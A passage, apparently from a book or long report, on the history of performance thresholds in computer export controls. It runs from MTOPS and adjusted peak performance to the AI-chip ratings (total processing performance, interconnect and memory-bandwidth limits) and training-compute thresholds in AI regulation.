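The ratio could even rank a faster machine below a slower one. Suppose the eight-processor server uses 490 watts, or 0.20 watts per MTOPS. A server with sixteen of the same processors rates 4,850 MTOPS, and if it uses 980 watts, it also uses 0.20 watts per MTOPS. But if its box is twice as large, dividing by box size gives it half the smaller server's ratio, and a lower ratio would have meant looser control. Exporters would still have had to calculate MTOPS, so it is hard to see what advantage the proposal offered.

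### LINPACK

Bell had argued in 1991 for limits based on test programs, and the committee took this idea more seriously. In a May 2000 paper, it called LINPACK an accepted industry standard. But it objected that a different operating system would change the result, and an exporter often doesn't know which one the customer will use.

Other software can matter far more. In 2006, Oak Ridge National Laboratory presented results for matrix multiplication, which takes up most of LINPACK's running time. Speed depended on the software library, the size of the problem and the size of the blocks the program divided it into, and good choices ran about ten times as fast as bad ones. The same machine could therefore score above or below a threshold depending on these choices, and an exporter could lower the score without changing the hardware. The government could require the best possible result, but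 someone would then have to show that no better one existed.

Industry representatives told GAO that companies would never agree on which benchmarks to use, and that once the government picked one, designers could get round its purpose. A benchmark also has to be run on a working machine, so a company that builds large systems to order would have to assemble one, or extrapolate from a smaller one, to find out whether it needed a licence.

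These drawbacks might have been acceptable if LINPACK had tracked the uses of concern, but slow memory barely lowers a machine's score on it. Relative to peak speed, NEC's vector machine scored only 1.25 times as high as Hitachi's machine with a thousand processors. A better test would have to include programs that use memory more heavily, and officials would have to decide how much weight to give each program.

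Route Fifty's *A benchmark of its own* (2007) describes how the Defense Department's High Performance Computing Modernization Program, which served 4,600 users, specified the computers it bought by those users' workload instead of generic performance goals. Most of the work fell into about ten categories. A buyer can do this because it knows what it will run. A licensing official has to rely on what the foreign customer discloses, and a customer with a weapons programme has a strong reason to misreport its workload. The committee recommended further study of LINPACK, which it thought might become more relevant for machines of around 100,000 MTOPS.

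### Thresholds that move by themselves

Sandia, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, described a way to set the threshold using an index based on sales. Every six months, or when industry petitioned, the Secretary of Commerce would determine which American microprocessors had entered mass production in the previous 180 days. The threshold would then be a multiple of the rating of one such chip. The chips of summer 2000 were rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so a multiple of eight would have given a threshold between 24,000 and 32,000. The administration's figure that August was 28,000, but it relied on a forecast of machines that were not yet on sale, while Sandia's method would have used only chips already in mass production.

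Under the same plan, a company would have had to sell perhaps 100 or 500 of a new computer at home before it could export the model to tier 2 or tier 3 countries. Experts doubted that the sales data would be reliable, and some industry representatives doubted that the government could keep up with the market. The most serious objection came from an official who told GAO that the idea was flawed because it had no basis in national security. Sales figures show how hard a product would be to control, which matters, but not what anyone could do with it. Industry experts put the market for traditional supercomputers from makers such as Cray, NEC and Fujitsu at about 300 a year. With a threshold of 100 sales, a successful American supercomputer might eventually have qualified for export as an ordinary commercial product.

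The other proposal was to require a licence for any computer fast enough to enter the Top500 list, or its top 250 or top 100. Supporters liked that the list used a public, repeatable benchmark and that one or two new chips could not suddenly shift the threshold. The list also covers machines built anywhere, so the threshold would have risen as foreign countries assembled faster computers.

A threshold based on the Top500 list would have had all the problems of LINPACK, plus doubts about the accuracy of the list's data. GAO objected in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that the entries were self-reported and that the list's producers admitted they might contain errors. The Commerce Department replied that the organisers could check any entry at random and that exaggeration would damage a manufacturer's reputation. That is a fair defence when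 companies want to rank highly. But if a high rank meant a licence application, exporters would have a reason to report low speeds, and the risk of being caught exaggerating would not deter them.

Both indexes still depend on an underlying performance measure. Sandia's plan needed a chip rating to multiply, so if MTOPS ranked two machines in the wrong order, the plan would have kept that order.

### Rating the machine it could become

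A customer could also buy a small configuration and enlarge it later. For example, a manufacturer could ship a computer with eight processor slots but only one 6,100-MTOPS chip without a licence, because the computer falls below the 28,000-MTOPS threshold. The buyer could then add seven more chips, none of which needs a licence on its own, and end up with about 48,800 MTOPS.

Some experts therefore proposed that exporters rate a machine by the largest configuration its owner could reach. This would have closed this loophole and worked with MTOPS or any other performance measure. But the largest configuration is hard to define if the slots also accept future chips, whose speed nobody knows yet. Critics told GAO that people could not apply the rule consistently, and others doubted that the computer industry would accept it.

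Officials mostly avoided the problem when they later wrote guidance for the new formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to rate a machine as shipped if only the manufacturer can unlock its extra speed, and to recalculate when someone unlocks it.

Buyers could link several computers after delivery without anyone in the United States knowing. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated in 2000 that clusters of commercial computers performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines, and that linking them added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. None of the committee's three options addressed linking after delivery, and probably no measure of a single computer could.

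### Adding memory and connections to the formula

The most direct answer to the complaints about CTP was to add the missing quantities to the formula. The director of the Defense Department's modernisation programme described to GAO a concept for controlling computers by the bandwidth between processor and main memory, perhaps together with the number of processors. The aim was to distinguish traditional supercomputers from mass-market systems. One of the programme's officials was worried about machines that could solve military problems that couldn't be split up to run on a cluster.

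Of the proposals, this one best tracked the uses of concern. The Cray T90's memory supplied 12 bytes for each floating-point operation at peak speed. A desktop like the 450 MHz Power Mac G4, with a typical memory connection of 800 MB/s and a 64-bit peak of 900 million FLOP/s, supplied about 0.9 bytes. A limit of, say, 4 bytes per operation would have easily separated the two.

However, a rule based on that ratio would have been easy to evade. If a designer doubled the number of arithmetic units in the T90 and left the memory alone, the ratio would fall from 12 to 6, even though the machine would be no slower at any task. Doubling them again would lower the ratio to 3, under the limit. A workable formula would therefore have to combine arithmetic and bandwidth in one rating.

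The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the 2006 rule that all the alternatives suggested since 1999, including formulas with memory or interconnect bandwidth, had raised problems of definition or needed even more proprietary data than CTP did. The rule gave no examples. One such problem is whether to use peak or sustained memory bandwidth, which could differ, as they did on the T3D. A formula that included connections between processors would have to weigh the data rate against the delay before each message arrives. McCalpin's model combines arithmetic and memory, but someone must first choose how many bytes a typical operation needs. For the two 400-million-FLOP/s processors with slow and fast memory, a value of 0.16 bytes makes the one with fast memory 1.2 times as fast as the other, and a value of 2 bytes makes it 3.1 times as fast.

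The objection about proprietary data is stronger for sustained bandwidth and the internal networks of large machines than for peak memory bandwidth, which manufacturers often advertised. Experts had trouble agreeing on some CTP values even when they had such details, and a formula that needed more details would also have been harder for officials to check.

### Adjusted peak performance

The Wassenaar members instead adopted a simpler formula in December 2005, on a proposal from the United States and Japan. Adjusted peak performance (APP) counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more:

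APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + ... + Wn × Rn

R, a processor's peak rate, is the number of these operations it completes per cycle multiplied by its clock speed. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The unit is the weighted teraflops (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second.

Each 200 MHz processor completes two operations per cycle, or 0.0004 trillion per second. For the machine with 256 of them:

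0.3 × 256 × 0.0004 = 0.031 WT

A vector machine with the same peak would rate 0.9 × 256 × 0.0004 = 0.092 WT. Both are far below the licensing limit of 0.75 WT. Reaching that limit would take 6,250 of the ordinary processors, or about 2,080 vector processors of the same speed.

| Machine | 64-bit peak (million FLOP/s) | CTP (MTOPS) | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Mac G4, 450 MHz | 900 | 2,775 | 0.00027 |
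| One Cray T90 processor | 1,818 | about 2,850 | 0.0016 |
| Eight 200 MHz processors, shared memory | 3,200 | 2,450 | 0.00096 |
| 256 processors, shared memory | 102,400 | 76,850 | 0.031 |
| 256 processors, separate memories, 5 MB/s each | 102,400 | 10,299 | 0.031 |

The Power Mac and the Cray processor, almost equal under CTP, now differ by a factor of six. The Power Mac also falls well below the eight-processor server that it outranked under CTP.

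APP was much easier to agree on. A multiplier and an adder together complete two operations per cycle whether they are one element or two. It also doesn't matter what counts as a processor, provided the exporter counts every operation once. An engineer can usually find the clock speed and operations per cycle in public documents.

Some computers were exceptions because they used chips that the customer could rewire for each task, so their floating-point speed was not fixed at the factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected manufacturers to base the rating on their own experience with such chips. For the SRC-7, the Bureau used a figure of 50 operations per cycle for each chip, which came from trials.

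Even an official example went wrong, or at least is hard to reproduce. In the 2006 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave 0.0384 WT for a 4 GHz Itanium chip with two cores, as an illustration of the projections behind a separate limit of 0.04 WT on software and technology. Its own guide, published eight months later, has Itanium 2 cores completing four operations per cycle. At that rate the answer is

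0.3 × 2 × 4 × 0.004 = 0.0096 WT

which is a quarter of the published figure. The bureau may have expected a future Itanium to complete 16 operations per cycle in each core, or somebody may have made a slip.

### A weight in place of a measurement

Tests of actual performance helped set the formula's two weights, 0.9 and 0.3, but exporters did not have to run any tests themselves. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials chose 0.9 after studying LINPACK results and the performance of vector machines on important applications. They described 0.3 as a rough approximation of how other machines compared over a representative range of programs.

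The Defense Department said that a working group had calculated APP for the machines on the Top500 list, compared the ranking with the department's own benchmark results, and found the two consistent. GAO could not confirm this, because the agencies did not document how many machines they had compared or which ones. GAO did not judge whether APP was the best of the alternatives.

A ratio of three to one is at least plausible, because it is close to the 3.1 that McCalpin's model gives for the processors with fast and slow memory when each operation needs 2 bytes, the amount he assumed for a fluid-dynamics program. But the weight depends on the type of processor, not on the memory attached to it. The official definition of a vector processor requires registers that hold at least 64 numbers, so shortening them to 63 would cut the processor's rating to a third. A designer could get round the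 rule this way, although the processor would lose some of the speed that customers were paying for.

APP was still a theoretical peak, with no term for memory or for the connections between processors. It dropped CTP's crude factor for channel speed, which is why the last two machines in the table have the same rating. Officials had corrected the ranking of vector machines as a class, but APP still misranked machines with ordinary processors relative to each other. Of the two machines compared earlier, the one with 128 processors and slow memory rates 0.0154 WT, twice the 0.0077 WT of the one with 64 processors and fast memory, although McCalpin's model predicts that they run ordinary programs at nearly the same speed.

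## Performance limits in export controls on AI chips

Adjusted peak performance counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, so a chip that works entirely on 16-bit numbers rates zero, however fast it is. This hardly mattered in 2006, but artificial intelligence has since created a large demand for such chips. A neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and it still gives good answers when each number has only 16 or 8 bits.

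In October 2022 the United States added entry 3A090 to its control list, for fast chips going to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security created the entry in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which gave chips their own rating, and revised that rating a year later. APP stayed in force alongside the new rating. In the revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau explained that 3A090 rates a single chip, while APP adds up the processors in a computer. By then the APP limit had risen from 0.75 WT in 2006 to 70 WT.

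### Total processing performance

The rating is called total processing performance (TPP). An engineer multiplies the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations a second × bit length

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, gives its A100 a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

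The limit was 4,800, so the A100 exceeded it by 4 per cent. Under the 2022 rule, which called the same product "bits x TOPS", a chip reached the limit at 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones.

Like CTP, TPP is a theoretical peak based on the manufacturer's published claims, and the highest result counts if the chip can work at several bit lengths. The one exception to using those claims is for chips that can skip zeros in a table of numbers. Their makers advertise up to twice the speed with skipping, but the Bureau of Industry and Security counts only the rate without it.

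TPP differs from CTP in how it weights short numbers. Suppose that a unit completes twice as many operations each time the word length halves:

| Word length (bits) | Trillions of operations a second | TPP | CTP of the unit (millions of MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 78 | 4,992 | 78 |
| 32 | 156 | 4,992 | 104 |
| 16 | 312 | 4,992 | 156 |
| 8 | 624 | 4,992 | 260 |
| 4 | 1,248 | 4,992 | 468 |

If a chip like the one in the Power Mac G4 split its registers into twice as many lanes by going from 16-bit to 8-bit operations, its CTP would rise by two thirds but its TPP would stay the same. This is because CTP includes a fixed credit for each operation, whatever its bit length, and TPP does not.

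TPP can still favour short numbers a little. Four 8-bit multipliers fit in roughly the space of one 16-bit multiplier. If a designer could keep all four supplied with data, the rate would quadruple and TPP would double. Designers usually only double the rate, because the registers and wiring deliver a fixed number of bits per cycle.

In 2022, a separate entry covered less powerful chips going to countries such as Iran and North Korea. It set a limit of 8 trillion operations per second and did not weight operations by bit length, so an 8-bit operation counted as much as a 64-bit one.

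### What counts as an operation

Companies told the bureau that they could not calculate the 2022 rating with confidence, because neither the rule nor the industry had a consistent definition of "operation". The rule counted arithmetic on whole numbers and floating-point numbers, as well as operations that only rearrange bits. One company asked whether that covered any data processing, including what a network router does. The bureau replied that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment.

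The Bureau of Industry and Security prescribed a different count for arithmetic units that do not carry out program instructions. A unit performed 2N − 1 operations each time it updated a result that depended on N inputs, and each stored weight counted as an input. Chip makers count two operations when a circuit multiplies an incoming number by a stored weight and adds the product to a running total. Read literally, the rule gives three operations if the number and the weight are the only inputs, or five if the running total is also an input. A chip that performs 100 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers would rate 3,200 by the makers' count and either 4,800 or 8,000 by the rule's.

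The bit length was also open to argument. The rule used the bit length of the operation's longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 8-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits for accuracy. A literal reading of the rule would treat this as a 32-bit operation and quadruple the rating, although the bureau's 8-bit example suggests it did not intend this.

These disputes resemble the one over whether the Xeon Phi's multiply-and-add hardware is one computing element or two, but far more now depended on the answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered writing a practitioner's guide, as it had for APP, with the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which had examined alternatives to MTOPS around 2000. It decided to simplify the rule instead. The Fab, an online book about the chip industry, describes the revised TPP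 as twice the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, multiplied by the bit length and summed over the whole chip. Chip makers also count each step as two operations, so an engineer can usually take the rate from a data sheet.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power suits regulation partly because it is easy to measure, report and verify. That is fair for a chip's arithmetic speed once officials have settled the definitions, which took the bureau a year. But companies whose chips fell just inside or outside 3A090 gained from chip properties that the rule did not limit, and seldom seem to have gained or lost from a disputed count of operations.

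### The interconnect test

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, which have to exchange results as they work. GAO had criticised MTOPS for ignoring the connections between processors, and the 2022 rule took account of them. A chip came under 3A090 only if it reached 4,800 and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) with other chips. That figure included traffic in both directions but excluded traffic to the chip's main memory. A company could not avoid the rule by slowing the links with a reversible setting, because the rule covered chips that users could program to reach 600 GB/s.

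The A100's links carried exactly 600 GB/s. In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia offered the A800 for the Chinese market. The A800 had the same arithmetic speed as the A100, and so the same rating of 4,992, but its links carried 400 GB/s, so it needed no licence under 3A090. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its China-specific chips around the interconnect limit and that this was legal.

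A short calculation gives an idea of how much the slower links cost. Suppose that a step of training keeps the arithmetic units busy for one second, and that each chip then exchanges 60 GB with the others:

A100: 1 + 60/600 = 1.10 seconds

A800: 1 + 60/400 = 1.15 seconds

The A800 is about 4 per cent slower than the A100. If the chips exchange 600 GB in each step, a step takes 2 seconds on the A100 and 2.5 seconds on the A800, which makes the A800 a fifth slower. It can never be more than a third slower, and a program that sends data while it calculates may run no slower. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2023 that chips the original limits did not cover could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

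The rule made this worse by covering only chips that reached both limits, so slow links exempted a chip from 3A090 however fast its arithmetic was. Nvidia's next chip, the H100, has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but its Chinese version, the H800, was also exempt because its links were slower. CTP's connection factor, k, had many other faults, but under it slow channels only lowered a machine's rating, and a machine with enough processors could still exceed the threshold.

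The bureau dropped the interconnect test in October 2023. When a company asked how to calculate the transfer rate, the bureau replied that it was keeping the parameter. However, the new limits do not contain it, and the law firm Baker McKenzie lists it as removed.

### Performance density

Buyers can get around a limit on single chips by buying more of a smaller chip, so the 2023 rule added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to The Fab, the area includes only logic made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in modern chips. Presumably this stops designers from lowering the density by attaching a large, cheap piece of older silicon.

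| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The rule covers any chip that fits at least one row. For chips in the second category, an exporter could notify the bureau and wait 25 days instead of applying for a licence. Apple could once have used a similar procedure for each Power Mac, notifying the government and waiting ten days.

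The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. If a designer cut it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density, so all three would still be in the top category. Four equal chips would each have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside the rule, although together they could do as much arithmetic as the original. The buyer would need more circuit boards and connections, and the bureau was probably relying on that added cost.

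A designer can also spread the arithmetic over more silicon. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 is outside every row if its density is below 3.2, which requires an area of at least 2,400/3.2 = 750 square millimetres. That is close to the largest chip that a factory can print in one piece. The rule thus lets a company sell a chip with modest arithmetic speed if the chip uses about as much silicon as the company's fastest chips.

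Gaming chips were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800 and their makers did not design or market them for data centres. Two chips with identical circuits could therefore have a different status if their makers marketed only one of them for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,285, which is above the limit. At the end of 2023, Nvidia introduced a reduced version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

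Density is also part of the bureau's definition of a supercomputer, which it used to restrict shipments to certain Chinese projects regardless of the individual chips' ratings. The definition covers a system with at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. Multiplying each rate by its word length, as TPP does, gives the same product. When a company asked what sort of connection made many processors one supercomputer, the bureau gave InfiniBand and Ethernet as examples. Under CTP and APP, machines joined by those networks had counted as separate. Critics of the definition also raised the familiar problem that an owner could enlarge a computer into a supercomputer after delivery without the exporter knowing.

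### Memory bandwidth and the H20

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. It can perform at most 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, a little below the limit of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, a little below the limit of 3.2. Its memory can deliver 4,000 GB/s, more than the H100's 3,350 GB/s, but neither TPP nor density includes memory performance.

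Memory speed matters because of how a language model writes. The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token it typically uses all of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. These are far too many to keep inside the processor, so the chip has to fetch them from memory again for every token. Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, which makes 70 GB to fetch:

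H20: 4,000 / 70 = 57 tokens a second

H100: 3,350 / 70 = 48 tokens a second

The arithmetic takes much less time. Each weight needs about two operations, so a token needs 140 billion. The H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for 2,100 tokens, so its arithmetic units are idle about 97 per cent of the time. It has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but serves a single user about a fifth faster. Memory bandwidth also gave the Cray T90 its large lead over a desktop on the Triad loop.

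A company with many users can get more tokens per second from a chip by answering them together, because the chip then fetches each weight once for the whole group. On the H20, about 37 conversations are enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, and beyond that the total stays at 2,100 tokens a second. The H100 can handle nearly 300 at once and produce about 14,000 tokens a second, almost seven times as many. Real groups gain less because the chip also has to store and fetch the earlier text of each conversation. Which chip is better therefore depends on how many people it serves at once, and TPP ranks the chips correctly only for large groups. Training is more like serving a large group, because the chip can apply the same weights to many pieces of text at once, though some newer training methods also have the model write a lot of text and learn from the results.

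In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to the company's notice to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The notice gave no formula for the combination, so an exporter could compare a chip with the H20 on either bandwidth alone but not on both together. A chip with slightly slower memory and much faster links might or might not have counted, so for a while the rule for such chips was as vague as the rules that numerical ratings had replaced.

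### Two limits at once

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a numerical threshold for memory bandwidth. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse to license 3A090 chips for data centres in China. Since 15 January 2026, they have decided case by case whether to license those with a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains total DRAM bandwidth as the combined speed of the connections between the chip and its DRAM, the usual kind of main memory. Global Trade Alert's *BIS eases license review policy for certain advanced computing exports to China* (2026), updated the day after the change, listed the policy as in force with no end date.

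The rule changed how officials treat licence applications, but not which chips need a licence, and its limits are far above the old ones. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives Nvidia's H200 a rate of 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 15,832. The H200 has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's competing MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The bureau named both chips as examples of what it meant to include. The TPP limit is less than half a per cent above the MI325X's TPP, a much narrower margin than the administration left in August 2000.

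A chip must now stay below both limits to qualify for the easier treatment, so slow memory cannot make up for too much arithmetic performance. Under the 2022 rule, a chip was controlled only if it reached both of that rule's limits, so falling below either one was enough to avoid control.

In 2006 the bureau rejected formulas that included memory bandwidth because of problems with definitions and proprietary data. Setting separate limits on operations and memory bandwidth avoids one of these problems, since nobody has to decide how to weigh memory traffic against operations. Bandwidth is also easier to establish for AI chips than it was for the computers of 2006. The chip's maker mounts the memory in the same package as the processor and advertises its speed, so the figure no longer depends on what a computer manufacturer installs. The advertised speed is still a peak rate, and a program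 may get less.

For the first time in this history, the controls also require a test of the product. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the specifications on a sample from each shipment. This is close to what Bell wanted in 1991. However, a test can prove that a chip exceeds a threshold but not that it falls below one, because a slow result may only reflect poor choices of software, like those in Oak Ridge's tests. To confirm that a chip's peak is below 21,000, the laboratory would also have to examine the design.

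Sampling works well if every chip of a model is the same. It works less well if only some differ from the specification. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a proposal for building devices into chips that would let countries check how others use them, calculate the chances for a similar inspection. If inspectors test one chip in a thousand and 1,000 of the chips are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is

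1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63 per cent

With 100 faulty chips it would be less than 10 per cent.

The applicant must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption, none of which has a limit. Officials can consider these figures in an individual case, but an exporter cannot know in advance how much they will count. A company also may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China as it ships to customers in the United States. A limit on single chips cannot restrict the total computing power a buyer acquires, because seven H20s can match the arithmetic speed of one H100.

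### Repairs or new targets

These changes can be seen as gradually repairing what MTOPS left out. TPP weights short numbers in proportion to their length, the 2023 rule clarified how to count operations, and the 2026 policy includes the memory term that critics of CTP had asked for. The exception is the interconnect test, which the bureau tried and abandoned, although links between chips matter more for training AI than they did for most computer buyers in the 1990s.

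But designers could also use every one of these limits as a target. In the MTOPS era, products mostly crossed thresholds by accident, as the Power Mac G4 did when it exceeded the limit for tier 3 countries. Since 2022, Nvidia has repeatedly produced chips just inside the rules, the first within a month, so products that exploit an omission in the formula now appear much sooner.

A performance limit permits any chip below it, so a chip just under the limit does not show that the limit has failed. The limit works to the extent that it makes designers give up what officials want to withhold. The RTX 4090 D had about a tenth less arithmetic speed than the RTX 4090, and arithmetic speed is what a TPP limit is meant to reduce. The A800 had a lower link speed, which slowed training by perhaps a few per cent, so the limit achieved almost nothing in that case. The result was mixed for the H20, which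 had less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed. This was a real disadvantage for training, but the H20 was no slower at generating text for one user at a time.

On this evidence, the repairs are worth making, but each one covers only the uses that regulators had foreseen. Regulators began limiting memory bandwidth after text generation had become a large use of AI chips, and another use could make memory capacity or link speed just as important. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments periodically revisit their controls on computing hardware, and Aarne and Petrie say that technical thresholds are always imperfect but still feasible.

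The January 2026 policy more directly discourages companies from designing chips to fall just under its limits. It applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it, so a company cannot develop a new one with a TPP of 20,999 and a bandwidth of 6,499 GB/s and expect the same treatment. The drawback is that the policy covers a fixed set of products. As manufacturers replace the H200 and the MI325X with newer models, fewer of the chips still in production will qualify, even if the new models are below both limits.

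## Training compute as a measure of AI capability

CTP and total processing performance (TPP) both rate hardware by its speed. Since 2023 governments have also picked out AI models for extra scrutiny based on their training compute, the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model.

Lewis's commentary on chip exports, *H200*, explicitly compares the current limits on AI chips with MTOPS. He recalls that buyers could get round the MTOPS threshold by combining slower chips, and that officials had to keep updating it as chips improved. Extending his comparison from chips to training compute is an inference. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), an argument against the AI thresholds, doesn't mention MTOPS, but the officials who administered it would have recognized several of her complaints.

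### Counting work instead of speed

FLOP/s measures how fast a machine can calculate, while FLOP counts the operations it has performed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 that runs for a week at its peak of 312 trillion operations a second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 53,000 times as much. A developer could reach it with 5,300 such chips in ten weeks or with 530 in a hundred weeks.

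A developer can also estimate the total before training starts, from the size of the model and the amount of text. For language models of the usual design, a common rule is

training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Running a token through the model takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

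6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is also the figure given by Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, a critique of rules based on model size.

This way of counting avoids one of CTP's worst faults. A chip with slow memory takes longer to train the model, but training still takes the same number of operations. Hooker also sees it as an advantage that the total does not depend on the hardware.

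Estimating training compute from the hardware, by multiplying chips by hours by speed, raises the same problem as composite theoretical performance, because a chip's peak speed can exceed its speed in use. If the arithmetic units are busy 40 per cent of the time, a total based on peak speed is two and a half times the actual figure. Hooker complained in 2024 that the rules did not say whether to use the theoretical or the measured figure.

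### The thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports | In force |
| US order 14110, models | More than 10^26 operations | Reports to the government | Rescinded |
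| US order 14110, biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Reports to the government | Rescinded |
| US order 14110, clusters | More than 10^20 operations a second | Reports to the government | Rescinded |

New York's RAISE Act, another state law on the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and it was rescinded on 20 January 2025, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025).

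Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a low price for renting chips. These estimates exclude the costs of staff and experiments.

The European threshold is less rigid than the MTOPS limits, under which an exporter could not argue that a computer rated at 28,001 MTOPS was really a 20,000-MTOPS machine. The law presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) poses "systemic risk" if it is above the threshold, but the developer can argue that its model doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data.

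The cluster threshold in order 14110 was closer to CTP, because it rated a machine by its speed. It applied only if the cluster's network also exceeded 100 gigabits a second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Like the first rule on AI chips, it therefore tested both arithmetic speed and connection speed. About 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips have a combined peak of 10^20 16-bit operations a second. At full speed they would complete 10^26 operations in under 12 days. A cluster a tenth as large would be exempt, but in about 116 days it could still train a model covered by the order.

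Proposals for international agreements use limits on both computing speed and total computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that a negotiator could set a threshold in FLOP, in FLOP/s or in another unit such as TPP. Inspectors need to find the machines to enforce either kind of limit, but to enforce a limit on total computation they also need to know what the machines have done.

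### From operations to capability

Developers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. More compute lowers the loss, and a lower loss usually goes with better performance on tasks. A model that performs better can usually do more harm if someone misuses it. Heim and Koessler describe training compute as a proxy for risk because of these three correlations, but concede that it is a very crude proxy because none of them is perfect.

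Hooker objects mainly to the second link. She argues that scaling laws predict loss, but lawmakers want to know at what point a model could help someone make a weapon, and performance on particular tasks often improves irregularly. She acknowledges that models' ability to write code has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. For many other abilities, researchers have fitted curves to fewer than a hundred models, too few to support a forecast far beyond the data.

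The only possible error in CTP was a difference between a computer's calculated speed and its measured speed. Both were in operations per second, so the specialists who met in 1997 could put the difference at up to a factor of two. No such estimate is possible for training compute, because an exam score or a success rate at finding software flaws has no fixed ratio to FLOP. Nobody can say, for example, that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP overrates one model by a factor of two and underrates another.

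Better methods also achieve more with each operation. Gupta and colleagues followed a family of image-recognition programs whose accuracy on a standard test rose from 81.8 to 84.4 per cent in less than a year, while the operations they needed fell by 42 per cent, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion. These operation counts must be for recognising one picture, because training on more than a million pictures takes far more. They are therefore only indirect evidence about training compute, although a program that needs fewer operations per picture usually takes less compute to train.

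Much of the evidence about small models has a similar weakness, because it compares numbers of weights, while the laws set their thresholds in operations. Hooker points out that the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many weights. By the rule above, the small Llama took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and Gupta and colleagues list Falcon at 3.8 × 10^24, about five times as much. The gap in operations is much smaller than the gap in weights because Meta trained the small model on far more text. Even so, the weaker model used about five times as much compute, which is bad for a measure of capability.

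The same caution applies to her figures from a public leaderboard of language models. The best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion weights rose from an average of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent in two years. Some of that improvement came from better data and methods, but some presumably came from training small models for longer, which would count towards a FLOP threshold.

Training compute can also misrank models from the same company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute for GPT-5, its new flagship, than for the earlier GPT-4.5. If so, one likely reason is that developers had begun to put more of their effort into training after the first, largest stage.

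### Computation after training

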